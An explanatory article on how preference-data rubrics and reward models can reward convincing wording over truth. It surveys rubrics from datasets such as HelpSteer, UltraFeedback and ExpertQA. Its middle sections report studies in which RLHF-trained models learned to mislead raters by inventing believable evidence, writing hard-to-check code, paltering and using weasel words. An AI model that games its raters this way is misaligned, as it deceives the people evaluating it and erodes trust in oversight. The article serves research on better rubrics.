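# Rating rubrics that reward persuasiveness alongside truth in preference data

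## How ratings become a training signal, and where persuasiveness enters

Developers train language models partly on preference data, which are records of which answers to a question were rated higher. The rater is usually a person, but sometimes a language model, called an AI grader, rates the answers instead. Many projects give raters a rubric, a set of written questions, scales and instructions in which each criterion covers one quality, such as correctness or clarity. Raters seldom have the time or expertise to verify everything they read, so a high rating may reflect how convincing or well made an answer seems as well as whether it is true. Training then pushes the model towards whatever earned the high ratings.

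### From the rater's screen to the trained model

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Vanuatu. One answer, "I'm not certain, but maybe it's Port Vila", is correct. Another, "I'm sure it's Luganville, the port on Espiritu Santo", is wrong, although Luganville is a port on that island. Both are adapted from sentences written for a trivia game in *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024). The game used obscure capitals so that players would have little except the wording to go on. In one version, 25 players saw only the opening words of each answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the matter up later. They relied on assured openings nearly 90% of the time, and on plain statements about as often. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

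A rater who has never heard of Port Vila is in much the same position. The rater sees the two answers side by side and marks a preference, often on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Developers commonly reduce that mark to a record of which answer won, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook. Where several people rate the same pair, an aggregation rule combines their verdicts; *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives majority rule as an example. Lambert warns that the winning answer is only better than the alternatives on the screen, and that all the answers, including the winner, may be wrong.

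Say that seven raters in ten pick Luganville. The developers now train a reward model, which takes in a question and an answer and puts out a single number, its prediction of how well raters would like the answer. The standard recipe assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B). This is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

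P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the raters' choices. For a seven-to-three split in favour of Luganville, the best fit puts its score ln(7/3), or about 0.85, above the other answer's. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. No particular score therefore means "true". The formula has no term for truth, so truth affects the scores only through its effect on the raters' choices.

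Developers then use the reward model to steer the policy, the language model they are trying to improve. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The whole process is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A simpler method, best-of-n selection, draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. If the policy names Luganville one time in five, and that answer always outscores its rivals, best-of-four selection returns it 59% of the time. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward model and train the policy on the rated pairs.

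Optimising a model for higher scores magnifies a bias already in those scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this effect for sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's false belief, and trace the bias back through the learned reward to the raters' preferences. The rating stage is therefore the natural place to look for the problem, and looking there requires some care about what a rating measures.

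### Truth, truth ratings, judged convincingness and measured persuasion

Discussions of preference data often run together four quantities. The figures in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Quantity | Where it comes from | For the Luganville answer |
|---|---|---|
| Truth by gold label | The best available verdict, from experts, tests or an answer key | False |
| Truth rating | A rater's score for how true the answer is | 4 out of 5, from a rater who does not know |
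| Judged convincingness | A rater's score for how convincing the answer is | 5 out of 5 |
| Measured persuasion, or belief shift | A reader's stated belief before and after reading | Confidence in Luganville goes from 20% to 75% |

A gold label can be wrong, but people usually produce it under far better conditions than a truth rating. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) took its gold labels from two existing datasets. For questions about long passages, three to five people had decided the right answer with no time limit. For programming problems, a solution had to pass a set of tests, 34 on average. The study's raters for the passage questions had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. Before any preference training had taken place, they were wrong a little over 40% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

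Health researchers have for years studied the difference between how convincing people judge a message to be and how much it measurably persuades them. In one trial of leaflets on physical activity, *Exploring the Interplay Between Message Format, Need for Cognition and Personal Relevance*, the questionnaire included the item "Was the material convincing?" with four options from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Researchers call such scores perceived message effectiveness. *Development and validation of the Alcohol Message Perceived Effectiveness Scale* repeats a definition of actual message effectiveness as the power to produce the intended effect on attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

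Perceived and actual persuasiveness are related to some degree. A meta-analysis, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, found a correlation of .41 between perceived effectiveness and attitude, after adjusting for measurement error. Critics object that a correlation across people need not hold across messages. For example, people already keen on exercise may rate every exercise leaflet highly and respond strongly to all of them, which produces a correlation but doesn't show which leaflet works better. This objection matters for preference data, which exist to rank answers. However, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* cites newer randomised work in which the anti-vaping advertisements that people found more persuasive left them less susceptible to vaping much later.

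Asking an AI grader to guess the belief shift is a poor way around the problem. The judgments of all the models in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) agreed only slightly with records of whether people had changed their minds. The models gave more weight than people did to topical overlap and signs of credibility, and less to novelty and emotional engagement. Persuasion also changes with exposure. In the experiments behind *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people followed a deceptive model less and less over successive questions but kept following a truthful one at a steady rate. A rater who sees each answer once, with no feedback, has no chance to learn to discount a deceptive model.

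The fifth and most common score is perceived quality, an overall mark given without a separate check of the facts. Each rater decides how much weight to give truth, convincingness, relevance, tone and other qualities. A "helpfulness" score also measures perceived quality when the instructions leave the term undefined. But if the instructions define helpfulness so that a false answer cannot be helpful, and raters have the means to check, the score comes close to a truth rating with usefulness added.

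### Explicit and implicit rewards for persuasiveness

A rubric rewards persuasiveness explicitly when it has an item for convincingness or general quality that counts towards the final score. Developers can see that item's weight and change it. The reward is implicit when raters favour persuasive answers without being asked to. Developers then have to infer from the ratings how much weight persuasiveness received.

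The clearest evidence for the implicit kind comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). One group of crowdworkers scored answers overall from 1 to 5, by whatever standards they thought important. A different group marked the same answers for ten kinds of error. Refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, much more than factual errors did. The researchers then used hidden instructions to make models write more assertively or more cautiously. A third group's ratings of assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality.

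That figure alone proves little, since better answers may simply sound more assured, as Hosking and colleagues acknowledge. The ratings for factual errors are stronger evidence. The researchers checked a subset of answers themselves and found that crowdworkers missed more errors when the writing was assertive. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. So a rubric that covers only truth can still implicitly reward sounding sure.

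In the public preference datasets that Zhou and colleagues examined, raters chose plain statements slightly more often than emphatically certain ones, and they marked down hedging. A reward model trained on those datasets penalised hedging much more heavily. Given only the opening words of an answer, it scored plain statements at 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty at 0.82 and hedges at −1.86.

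Some penalty for hedging is reasonable when the answer is correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) say a good reward model should rank answers in this order, from best to worst: correct and direct, correct and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and direct. They tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard leaderboard, and all five scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it out fell by 22.6% on average. In the Vanuatu case, this would mean scoring a direct but wrong answer, Luganville, above a hedged but correct one, Port Vila, because of the wording alone.

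Developers can also overcorrect for unstated rewards. Older reward models favour long answers, so developers have curated their data to remove this bias. Fein and colleagues found that several newer models penalise length so heavily that a short wrong answer can score higher than a long correct one.

### The case for rewarding persuasiveness

None of this shows that raters should ignore persuasiveness. Lambert's lecture gives two answers to why the sky is blue. One describes how air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff", and concludes that "it's basically just physics". Neither is exactly false, so it would be hard to separate them by scoring only falsehoods. Readers need reasons, order and clear sentences, which also make an answer convincing.

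A true answer that nobody believes also does little good. This is why health campaigns test messages for persuasiveness before spending scarce money on them, and Zhou and colleagues' trivia game shows the same problem on a small scale. Players scored a point for relying on a correct answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking it up. When the assistant's confidence matched its accuracy, players made the right choice 97% of the time. When it sometimes hedged correct answers, they made the right choice only 66% of the time in the affected rounds, because they didn't rely on those answers. Confident wrong answers did less damage at first, with players choosing correctly 76% of the time, but the damage lasted. Once the assistant's confidence matched its accuracy again, players who had seen needless hedging recovered to 98%, while those who had seen false confidence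 reached only 86%. With about 25 players in each condition, the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern suggests that a rubric should reward confidence when the answer justifies it, which requires somebody to check the answer.

A further argument is that rewarding good arguments indirectly favours true answers, because truth is easier to defend than falsehood. Experiments on two-sided debates give this some support, but it applies much less to a single answer, where no opponent is there to expose errors.

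### Three possible harms

If training rewards persuasiveness at the expense of truth, it could cause several kinds of harm, and evidence of one kind is not evidence of the others.

- Accuracy falls: by the gold label, the trained model gives fewer correct answers than before.
- Accuracy stays flat while approval rises: raters accept more answers, although no more of them are right.
- Errors become harder to spot: the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept as right, goes up.

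An example shows why the last two need separate measurements. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are correct, and raters accept 45 of the correct ones and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, so approval is 61%. After training, 60 are still correct, but approval has risen to 73%. If the twelve extra acceptances all went to correct answers, perhaps because the model now explains them better, the false positive rate (the share of wrong answers that raters accept) is still 40% and the change is welcome. If they all went to wrong answers, that rate has risen to 70%. Accuracy and approval are the same in both cases. A rise in accuracy doesn't rule out the last harm either, since the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

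Wen and colleagues trained models with two reward models for questions about a passage and an automatic reward for programming. Raters' approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the false positive rate, which is how often raters accepted a wrong answer, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model, from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other, and from 29.6% to 47.9% in programming. The trained models invented more believable evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests that raters wrote on the spot.

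These figures should be heavily discounted. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that, for the passage questions, the reward model never saw the passage, and the policy saw so little of it that about 86 to 88% of questions were unanswerable. Without the passage, a reward model can only score how an argument sounds. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with a newer model, full passages and other repairs, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, so it is still unknown whether the remaining errors had become harder to spot. The practical lesson for rubric designers is to give raters and reward models the material they need to check an answer, because without it they have little to reward except persuasiveness.

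A model can also mislead without stating anything false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a top satisfaction score to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to leave a false impression). Paltering would go undetected if the gold label were based on checking each statement separately.

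## Choosing what raters are asked: the rubrics of published datasets

How well a misleading answer scores depends partly on what raters are asked, and companies rarely publish those questions. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) complain in *HelpSteer2* that Meta disclosed little about the preference data for its Llama 2 model beyond the number of comparisons, which was over a million. Public datasets are therefore the best place to see real rubrics. Of those described here, only HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) is later than 2024, and the older sets contain answers from models far weaker than today's. But anyone who writes a rubric still faces the same choices about wording.

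### One overall verdict

Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, has almost no rubric. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad", with no definition of "better" to follow. Voters know what they wanted, whereas hired raters have to guess, and some voters can test an answer, for instance by running the code. But a voter who asks a factual question, such as what the capital of Vanuatu is, usually has only the wording to judge by, and length and formatting influence the votes.

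OpenAI gave its labellers much more guidance for InstructGPT, which it described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The labellers scored each answer from 1 to 7 for overall quality, ticked boxes for particular faults, and ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Their instructions defined helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and set out which should take priority in a conflict. Helpfulness came first in the rankings used to train the reward model, so a labeller could follow the instructions and still rank a useful, well-written answer with an error above a duller answer without one. For the final evaluation of the finished model, truthfulness and harmlessness came first, unless one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medicine or law.

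### Evidence in place of truth

Checking a long answer can mean repeating the research behind it. In OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), the model searched the web and supplied quotations with its answer, so that labellers could judge the claims against the quotations. Labellers marked how well each claim was supported, compared two answers on several points, and then rated on a five-point scale which was more useful overall. OpenAI trained the reward model only on that final rating. The WebGPT researchers warned that this method rewards a model for choosing quotations that labellers will find convincing, even if they misrepresent the evidence as a whole.

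DeepMind's GopherCite also quoted its sources. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had raters answer two questions about each answer in a pair before choosing between them. The first was whether the answer was plausible, meaning "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation", which a false answer can be. The second was whether the quotation supported the answer, which required evidence "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters had to say no if they knew the answer was false or needed any further information, so they could use their own knowledge to mark an answer unsupported but not to fill gaps in the evidence.

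The second question is strict, but it measures whether the evidence convinced the rater. If a web page wrongly called Luganville the capital, a rater who didn't know the right answer should have marked the Luganville answer as supported. Menick and colleagues acknowledge that supported claims can be false, and their system did not screen out untrustworthy sources. Raters then used both questions and some secondary criteria to pick the answer they preferred, with ties allowed. The reward model learned to predict that preference, with the two yes-or-no verdicts as extra targets. To join the pool of raters, contractors had to match the researchers' preferences on 85% of a set of test items.

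### Separate criteria with human raters

Nvidia recruited about 1,000 raters in the United States for HelpSteer2 through the data company Scale AI. At least three of them scored each answer from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The project dropped prompts that contained code because the raters lacked the expertise to judge the answers.

The "Correctness" criterion in HelpSteer2 covers completeness as well as truth, so an answer can drop from 4 to 3 for leaving something out, even if it contains no false statements. Raters could also tick a box for "Contains incorrect information", which distinguishes false answers from incomplete ones if whoever uses the data keeps the tick-box responses. Raters also recorded their confidence in the correctness score, and chose "Not confident/Unsure" when they couldn't verify key information.

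Raters could also reward convincing writing through two of the other criteria, helpfulness and coherence. Helpfulness came first on the form, with the gloss "overall quality rating", and coherence covered how "lucid, cogent, and self-consistent" the answer was. One worked example in the guidelines gives a paragraph about a pop song and the question of whether it contains religious comments. A bare "No" earns 4 for both correctness and helpfulness, while a full sentence with the same content earns 4 for correctness but only 3 for helpfulness. Raters who followed that example would reward brevity, but in other cases the helpfulness score could reward polish. Neither end of the complexity and verbosity scales is better, so developers can use them to measure expert-sounding or long-winded prose without automatically rewarding it. The top score for complexity means that an expert in the field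 could have written the answer.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters scored the two answers to a prompt and then compared them. They had seven options: either answer could be slightly better, better or much better than the other, or neither could be valid. The researchers left out a tie to discourage raters from avoiding a choice. Under the guidelines, raters judged the answers on instruction-following, correctness, formatting and clarity, in that order. They were to search the internet when unsure of the facts, and to favour an answer that expressed uncertainty when the question had no definite answer.

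That wording is careful, but it gives the same label to two different judgments. Raters were to choose "much better" when one answer was correct and the other wasn't, and also when the answers differed greatly in readability and formatting. Only the rater's written justification shows which reason applied, and a reward model trained on the label alone doesn't get that information.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) has the most recent of these rubrics. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions took part. Science and mathematics raters needed a relevant degree, and code raters needed experience as software engineers. Raters could check facts with a search engine but not a language model. They scored correctness first and helpfulness last, as an overall mark that took account of everything else, and had to justify the helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. The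 rubric no longer includes the confidence box for correctness.

The guidelines also cover errors of unequal weight. Suppose someone asks who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly says Spain but gets the date and the city wrong, and the other says England with the right date and city. Raters should prefer the first answer, even though it has more errors, because the user asked about the winner.

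The 2025 rubric is looser than its predecessor in one respect. Raters now base their preference first on the overall helpfulness score, which also determines the strength of that preference, and second on correctness. Persuasive writing can therefore affect the comparison through the overall score before raters consider accuracy separately. Of the raters' short written reasons, 49.4% contained words related to correctness and 49.5% contained words related to coherence. In science and mathematics, the figures were 62.4% for correctness and 56.5% for coherence. The method is crude because it only looks for words on a list, but it suggests that clear writing mattered to these raters about as often as correctness did.

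HelpSteer3-Preference also leaves out some of the questions on which persuasive errors do the most harm. Raters had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This avoids bad ratings in fields where few raters are competent, but a reward model trained on the data is not directly trained to judge such answers.

### Separate criteria with an AI grader

In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) replaced the human raters with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They collected about 64,000 prompts and had four models, drawn from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 then scored the four answers together, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each point on each scale had a written description, and GPT-4 had to give a rationale with every score.

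The distinction between truthfulness and honesty is unusual and useful. An answer is truthful if it fits the prompt and real-world knowledge and doesn't contradict itself, and honest if it shows awareness of what the model does and doesn't know and expresses doubt where doubt is due. The honesty scale comes closest to rewarding only justified confidence. To help the grader judge honesty, Cui and colleagues used two prompt collections that came with reference answers. Without a reference answer, the truth rating can be no better than the grader's own knowledge.

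Rubrics can also reward persuasive qualities through criteria other than truthfulness. In one published example, the user asks when to take vitamin D supplements, and GPT-4 scores the answers for instruction-following. It gives the shortest answer 3, a longer one 4 and the two longest 5, and cites missing detail as the reason for the lower scores. One of the answers that scored 5 recommends taking the supplement after time in the sun because sunlight helps the body make vitamin D, which is a weak reason for that timing. An answer that looks thorough can therefore gain points for instruction-following whatever its truthfulness score, and the usual practice of averaging the four scores includes those points in the overall score.

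### Experts judging single sentences

*EXPERTQA* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) has the most demanding truth ratings in this group. Its raters were 484 experts from 32 fields, each with formal education and at least three years' work in their field. They wrote questions from their own work and then judged language models' answers. Each expert first rated the usefulness of the whole answer on a three-step scale from "Useful" to "Not useful at all", then judged whether the cited evidence supported each sentence and whether the sentence was relevant and correct.

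Experts rated each sentence as definitely correct, probably correct, unsure, likely incorrect or definitely incorrect. "Definitely correct" required the expert to be sure of every word. Only a little over half the sentences got that rating, which isn't surprising, since the instructions also capped checking at two or three minutes per sentence.

Experts judged usefulness only by whether an answer dealt with the question, so their usefulness ratings could differ from their other judgements. They found 87 to 89% of GPT-4's answers useful when the model wrote from memory, against 73 to 80% for systems that looked up sources first. But when GPT-4 cited sources from memory, more than 60% of the time it named believable websites whose pages had nothing to do with the claim. In a dataset that recorded only usefulness, the model with the worse references would have scored higher. Malaviya and colleagues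 suggest that the gap in usefulness may also arise because looked-up material is sometimes irrelevant and makes answers less direct.

### Collections that ask for convincingness outright

Researchers who study argument have asked people directly how convincing a text is. *Which argument is more convincing?* (Habernal and Gurevych, 2016) describes UKPConvArg, a collection built from short arguments on two debate websites. Each pair of arguments defended the same side of the same issue. Five crowdworkers judged each of nearly 17,000 pairs, choosing the more convincing argument or calling the two equal, and wrote a sentence explaining why. They were told to be objective, to set aside their own position, and not to judge the truth of the proposition under debate.

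In one pair, the writer arguing for compulsory physical education blames lack of exercise for 112,000 deaths so far in 2011. Four of the five workers found this argument more convincing than the other, and one of them praised it for using statistics. The fifth called the pair equal because neither argument cited any evidence. The workers did not have to check whether the figure was right. That is reasonable in a study of argument, where the issue often has no correct answer, but it would be a poor way to choose between answers to factual questions. In a sample of 200 explanations, the two researchers found that workers very commonly praised an argument for giving reasons, examples or facts. For *What makes a convincing argument?*, Habernal and Gurevych later built a corpus from 26,000 such explanations, with labels for the particular strengths and flaws that made one argument win.

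IBM researchers published several related collections in 2019 and 2020. In their best-known question, they asked annotators whether, leaving their own opinion aside, they would recommend that a friend use the argument as it stands in a speech on the topic. Annotators answered yes or no, and the researchers combined several people's answers into a score. The question invites annotators to think about an audience, but there is no separate question about whether the argument's facts are true. In *Persuasion Index*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) class both UKPConvArg and the IBM collections as records of judged convincingness, not of measured persuasion.

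Wachsmuth and others (2017) divide argument quality into three parts. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it. It is effective if it persuades its audience, which they break down into credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness and arrangement. It is reasonable if it helps to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept, which includes answering likely objections. Three experts scored arguments as low, medium or high on each point, and could also say they were unable to judge.

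Cogency comes nearest to truth, because it requires acceptable premises, meaning ones that a rational person could believe. The distinction between cogency and effectiveness is valuable for rubric writers, because a rubric could reward cogency and only record effectiveness. The answer "I'm sure it's Luganville" may be highly effective with readers who have never heard of either town, but it offers no acceptable premise. In practice, however, the two qualities overlap. *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning* (Simpson and Gurevych, 2018) cites a finding by Wachsmuth and others that ordinary people's comparisons of convincingness correlate with quality ratings based on the theory.

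### The rubrics side by side

| Dataset | Who rates | What they record | Separate truth question? | Where convincingness can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (from 2023) | Site visitors | One vote: A, B, tie or both bad | No | The whole vote |
| InstructGPT (2022) | OpenAI's labellers | Score of 1–7, tick-boxes, ranking of 4–9 answers | Truthfulness is one ground for the ranking | The ranking, which put helpfulness first in training |
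| WebGPT (2021) | OpenAI's labellers | Support for claims, then a five-step comparison | Through the quoted evidence | Choice of quotations; overall usefulness |
| GopherCite (2022) | Screened contractors | Plausible? Supported? Then a preference or tie | Through the quoted evidence | "Sufficient to convince you"; the preference |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | About 1,000 US raters | Five scores of 0–4 | Yes, merged with completeness | Helpfulness, coherence |
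| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | The same pool | Six strengths of preference, or neither valid | Second of four grounds | Formatting, clarity |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | Over 6,400 raters, many of them specialists | Five scores of 1–5, then a preference | Yes, merged with completeness, and asked first | Overall helpfulness, coherence |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | GPT-4 | Four scores of 1–5 | Yes, with honesty as another criterion | Helpfulness, instruction-following |
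| ExpertQA (2023) | Experts, on their own questions | Usefulness of the answer; support, relevance and correctness of each sentence | Yes, for each sentence | Usefulness |
| UKPConvArg (2016) | Five crowdworkers per pair | More convincing argument, or equal | No | It is the question |
| IBM argument quality (2019–20) | Crowd annotators | Fit for a friend's speech? Yes or no | No | It is close to the question |
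| Wachsmuth and others (2017) | Three experts | Low, medium or high on 15 points | Partly, as acceptable premises | Effectiveness |

### Overall scores, separate criteria and pairs

An overall score is cheap to collect and lets raters consider qualities the rubric's author didn't anticipate, but it doesn't show how much weight the raters gave to truth. If raters score each criterion separately, developers can change that weight without collecting new ratings.

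Scoring criteria separately is unlikely to produce a much better reward model. Cui and colleagues trained one version on the average of GPT-4's four separate scores and another on its single overall score, mixing the same additional datasets into both. The two versions were within about one percentage point of each other on three sets of human preferences. On the WebGPT comparisons, which neither had seen in training, the version with separate scores picked the human favourite 65.2% of the time, against 62.0% for the other. Separate scoring may not fully explain that gap, because GPT-4 gave its separate scores to four answers at once and its overall scores to one answer at a time. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues found a slight difference in the other direction. Training on helpfulness alone gave 93.0% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and training on all five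 criteria gave 92.4%. The stronger argument for separate criteria is that they allow an audit, but only if raters judge the criteria separately, and in HelpSteer2 the scores for helpfulness and correctness were closely correlated.

Dataset designers also have to choose between collecting scores and collecting comparisons. Simpson and Gurevych give the usual case for comparisons: they take less mental effort, and it doesn't matter if one rater is generous and another is harsh. Comparisons also detect smaller differences. When two answers in HelpSteer2 had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them 45.5% of the time. Comparison seems the better choice for convincingness, where a score of 3 out of 5 has no agreed meaning.

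Pairwise comparison seems worse than absolute scoring for judging truth, since comparing two wrong answers still produces a winner, probably the more persuasive one. A "neither is valid" option reduces that risk. HelpSteer3-Preference excludes a pair if even one rater chooses this option, which keeps the better-sounding of two bad answers from entering the training data as the preferred response. This depends on raters noticing that both answers are wrong. Absolute scores with a written description for each step avoid the need to pick a winner, and a project can collect both kinds of judgement in one sitting, as Nvidia did.

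Removing the option to declare a tie doesn't eliminate ties. In the version of UKPConvArg that keeps one crowdworker's verdict for each pair, about 22% of the verdicts are "equal". HelpSteer2-Preference had no such option, yet 22% of its pairs still averaged out to no preference because raters disagreed. The match between the two figures is a coincidence, but the HelpSteer2-Preference result suggests that forbidding ties may turn some of them into disagreement. Allowing ties also has a drawback. Habernal and Gurevych found that "equal" verdicts made the results less consistent, more often implying that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. When these verdicts were excluded, convincingness behaved much like a proper ranking.

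### Order, doubt and the size of a claim

HelpSteer2 put helpfulness first on the form, and HelpSteer3-Preference put it last. The argument for putting it last is that raters who start with correctness have to look for errors before they commit to an overall opinion. Putting it first has the argument that a first impression is closer to what ordinary users experience. Putting it last seems safer for getting accurate truth ratings, but Nvidia also changed the raters and the justification rules, so comparing the two datasets can't show how much the order matters.

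An "I cannot tell" option is more valuable for truth than for preference. People can nearly always say which of two answers they like better, and forcing them to choose may make them read more closely. They can't always say which is true. A rater who must give the Luganville answer a number will record an impression, and the number will look exactly like one from somebody who checked. The rubrics handle doubt in different ways:

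- GopherCite counted it against the answer, which suits a system that has to prove its claims but would punish true answers with thin evidence elsewhere.
- ExpertQA made "Unsure" the middle step of the scale. Anyone who converts the steps to numbers from 1 to 5 will then treat "I don't know" as "half right".
- HelpSteer2 kept the score and recorded confidence next to it, so developers can discard doubtful ratings or send the answer to an expert.

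Recording raters' confidence separately from their scores preserves the most information, but it helps only if someone later uses the confidence ratings. Discarding the scores raters were unsure of will mostly remove data on hard questions, so the model will learn mostly about easy ones.

Finally, a truth rating can apply to a whole answer or to each claim in it. Answers in ExpertQA average about six sentences. If each sentence had an independent 95% chance of being true, the whole answer would have only about a 74% chance of being free of error, and a rater skimming it could easily miss the faulty sentence. Rating each sentence makes the error easier to find, but it is slow. ExpertQA's experts spent nearly 14 minutes on each answer, or about $3.50 at their rate of $15 an hour. Malaviya and colleagues decided against splitting sentences into still smaller claims because of the expense.

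Averaging sentence ratings can also mislead. If a user asks only for the capital of Vanuatu, an answer with five true sentences about the country and one that names the wrong capital would score 83%, even though it gets the one requested fact wrong. A model could raise its average further by adding true but uninformative sentences. ExpertQA's relevance rating offers some protection against this. Experts judged 30 to 40% of sentences less than very relevant, including some that merely restated the question. To catch paltering, a rubric that rates claims one by one also needs a question about the whole answer, such as whether a reader who believed all of it would form an accurate impression.

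## Keeping truth ratings independent of how convincing an answer is

Most of the newer rubrics have a separate question about truth, and the dataset stores those ratings in their own column. The ratings may still depend a good deal on what the rater thought of the writing. If they do, a developer who gives the truth ratings extra weight is also giving some extra weight to style.

### An experiment with ten kinds of error

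In their 2023 experiments, Hosking and colleagues examined what an overall score covers and whether separate marks for each error are more trustworthy. The prompts asked for summaries of news articles, sales descriptions based on product specifications, and answers to how-to questions. Four language models answered the prompts, and a human-written text served as a fifth answer. Crowdworkers read the answers in pairs and marked each one yes or no for ten types of error. An answer could be harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, off topic, badly formatted or factually wrong. It could also refuse a reasonable request, contradict itself, misreport something in the request (which the researchers call inconsistency), or overstep what a chatbot can do, for instance by offering to make a phone call.

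The researchers then looked for the weights that best predicted the other group's overall scores from these error marks:

overall score ≈ b − w₁e₁ − w₂e₂ − … − w₁₀e₁₀

Here b is the predicted score of an answer with no marked errors, each e is 1 if the workers marked that error and 0 if they didn't, and each w is the number of points that error takes off the score. The fitting method, Lasso regression, penalises large weights and sets the weight of a poor predictor to exactly zero. Six of the ten errors kept a nonzero weight. Inconsistency and factual errors each lowered the predicted score far less than a refusal did.

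The errors with zero weight each appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, so the zeros don't mean that workers would have tolerated them. Workers also agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind. Regression tends to give a noisily measured predictor too small a weight, so the low weight for factual errors may come partly from unreliable marking rather than indifference to truth.

The researchers also included "distractors", answers the model had written for a different prompt. These were off topic but no more likely to be false. For example, "Port Vila is the capital of Vanuatu" is true even when the question is about pruning roses. Workers rated the distractor below its on-topic counterpart more than 97% of the time. But they also marked distractors as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although their instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the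 request. They didn't mark them as more repetitive or worse formatted. Their disapproval affected their judgments of errors that take work to verify, but not of some that are easy to see, even though other people gave the overall scores.

In the second experiment, the hidden instruction for assertiveness asked for answers written "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". Another pair of instructions asked for either technical language or words suited to a child. These instructions could have changed how many errors the answers actually contained, so Hosking and colleagues checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. They left refusals out of the main comparison because the instruction to be cautious had raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% of answers.

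Crowdworkers missed more inconsistencies in assertive answers, as well as more factual errors. The cautious answers apparently contained fewer factual errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but workers gave them no credit for this. The researchers also found fewer factual errors in answers with complex language, but the workers' error counts hardly changed, so here the workers ignored a stylistic cue that would have helped them.

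Perceived quality had a correlation of 0.53 with complexity and 0.68 with assertiveness. The link with assertiveness varied between models. For the same quality score, answers from Cohere's Command 52B were less assertive than answers from Meta's Llama 2 13B, so raters can like an answer that is less assertive.

The researchers who supplied the gold labels knew their own hypothesis, and they acknowledge that their labels aren't strictly unbiased. The models were also far weaker than today's. Current models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining errors may be harder for raters to notice than the ones these workers missed.

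### Why an assured answer seems true

Psychologists use the term "halo effect" when a rater's general impression influences scores that are meant to be separate. The rater may form an overall opinion first and fit the scores to it, let one striking quality influence the other scores, or not understand how two criteria differ.

Much of the evidence comes from school writing, where markers also give several scores to one text. *Pursuing fair writing assessment* compared scores from 200 trainee teachers with expert ratings. Each trainee scored four stories by sixth-grade pupils on aspects such as coherence, vocabulary and punctuation. Spelling and vocabulary influenced the other scores most. The trainees' marks for communicative effect and for grammar depended mainly on qualities other than the one being marked. In an experiment, Jansen and colleagues varied the number of spelling errors in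 essays by learners of English, and 51 trainee teachers gave the misspelt versions lower marks on almost every characteristic.

A rubric's layout can add to the problem. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) studied a large standardised test of story writing and found that the usual grid layout produced a pattern that people would normally attribute to the halo effect. Rubrics for language models that give every criterion the same number of steps, such as HelpSteer2's, resemble that design.

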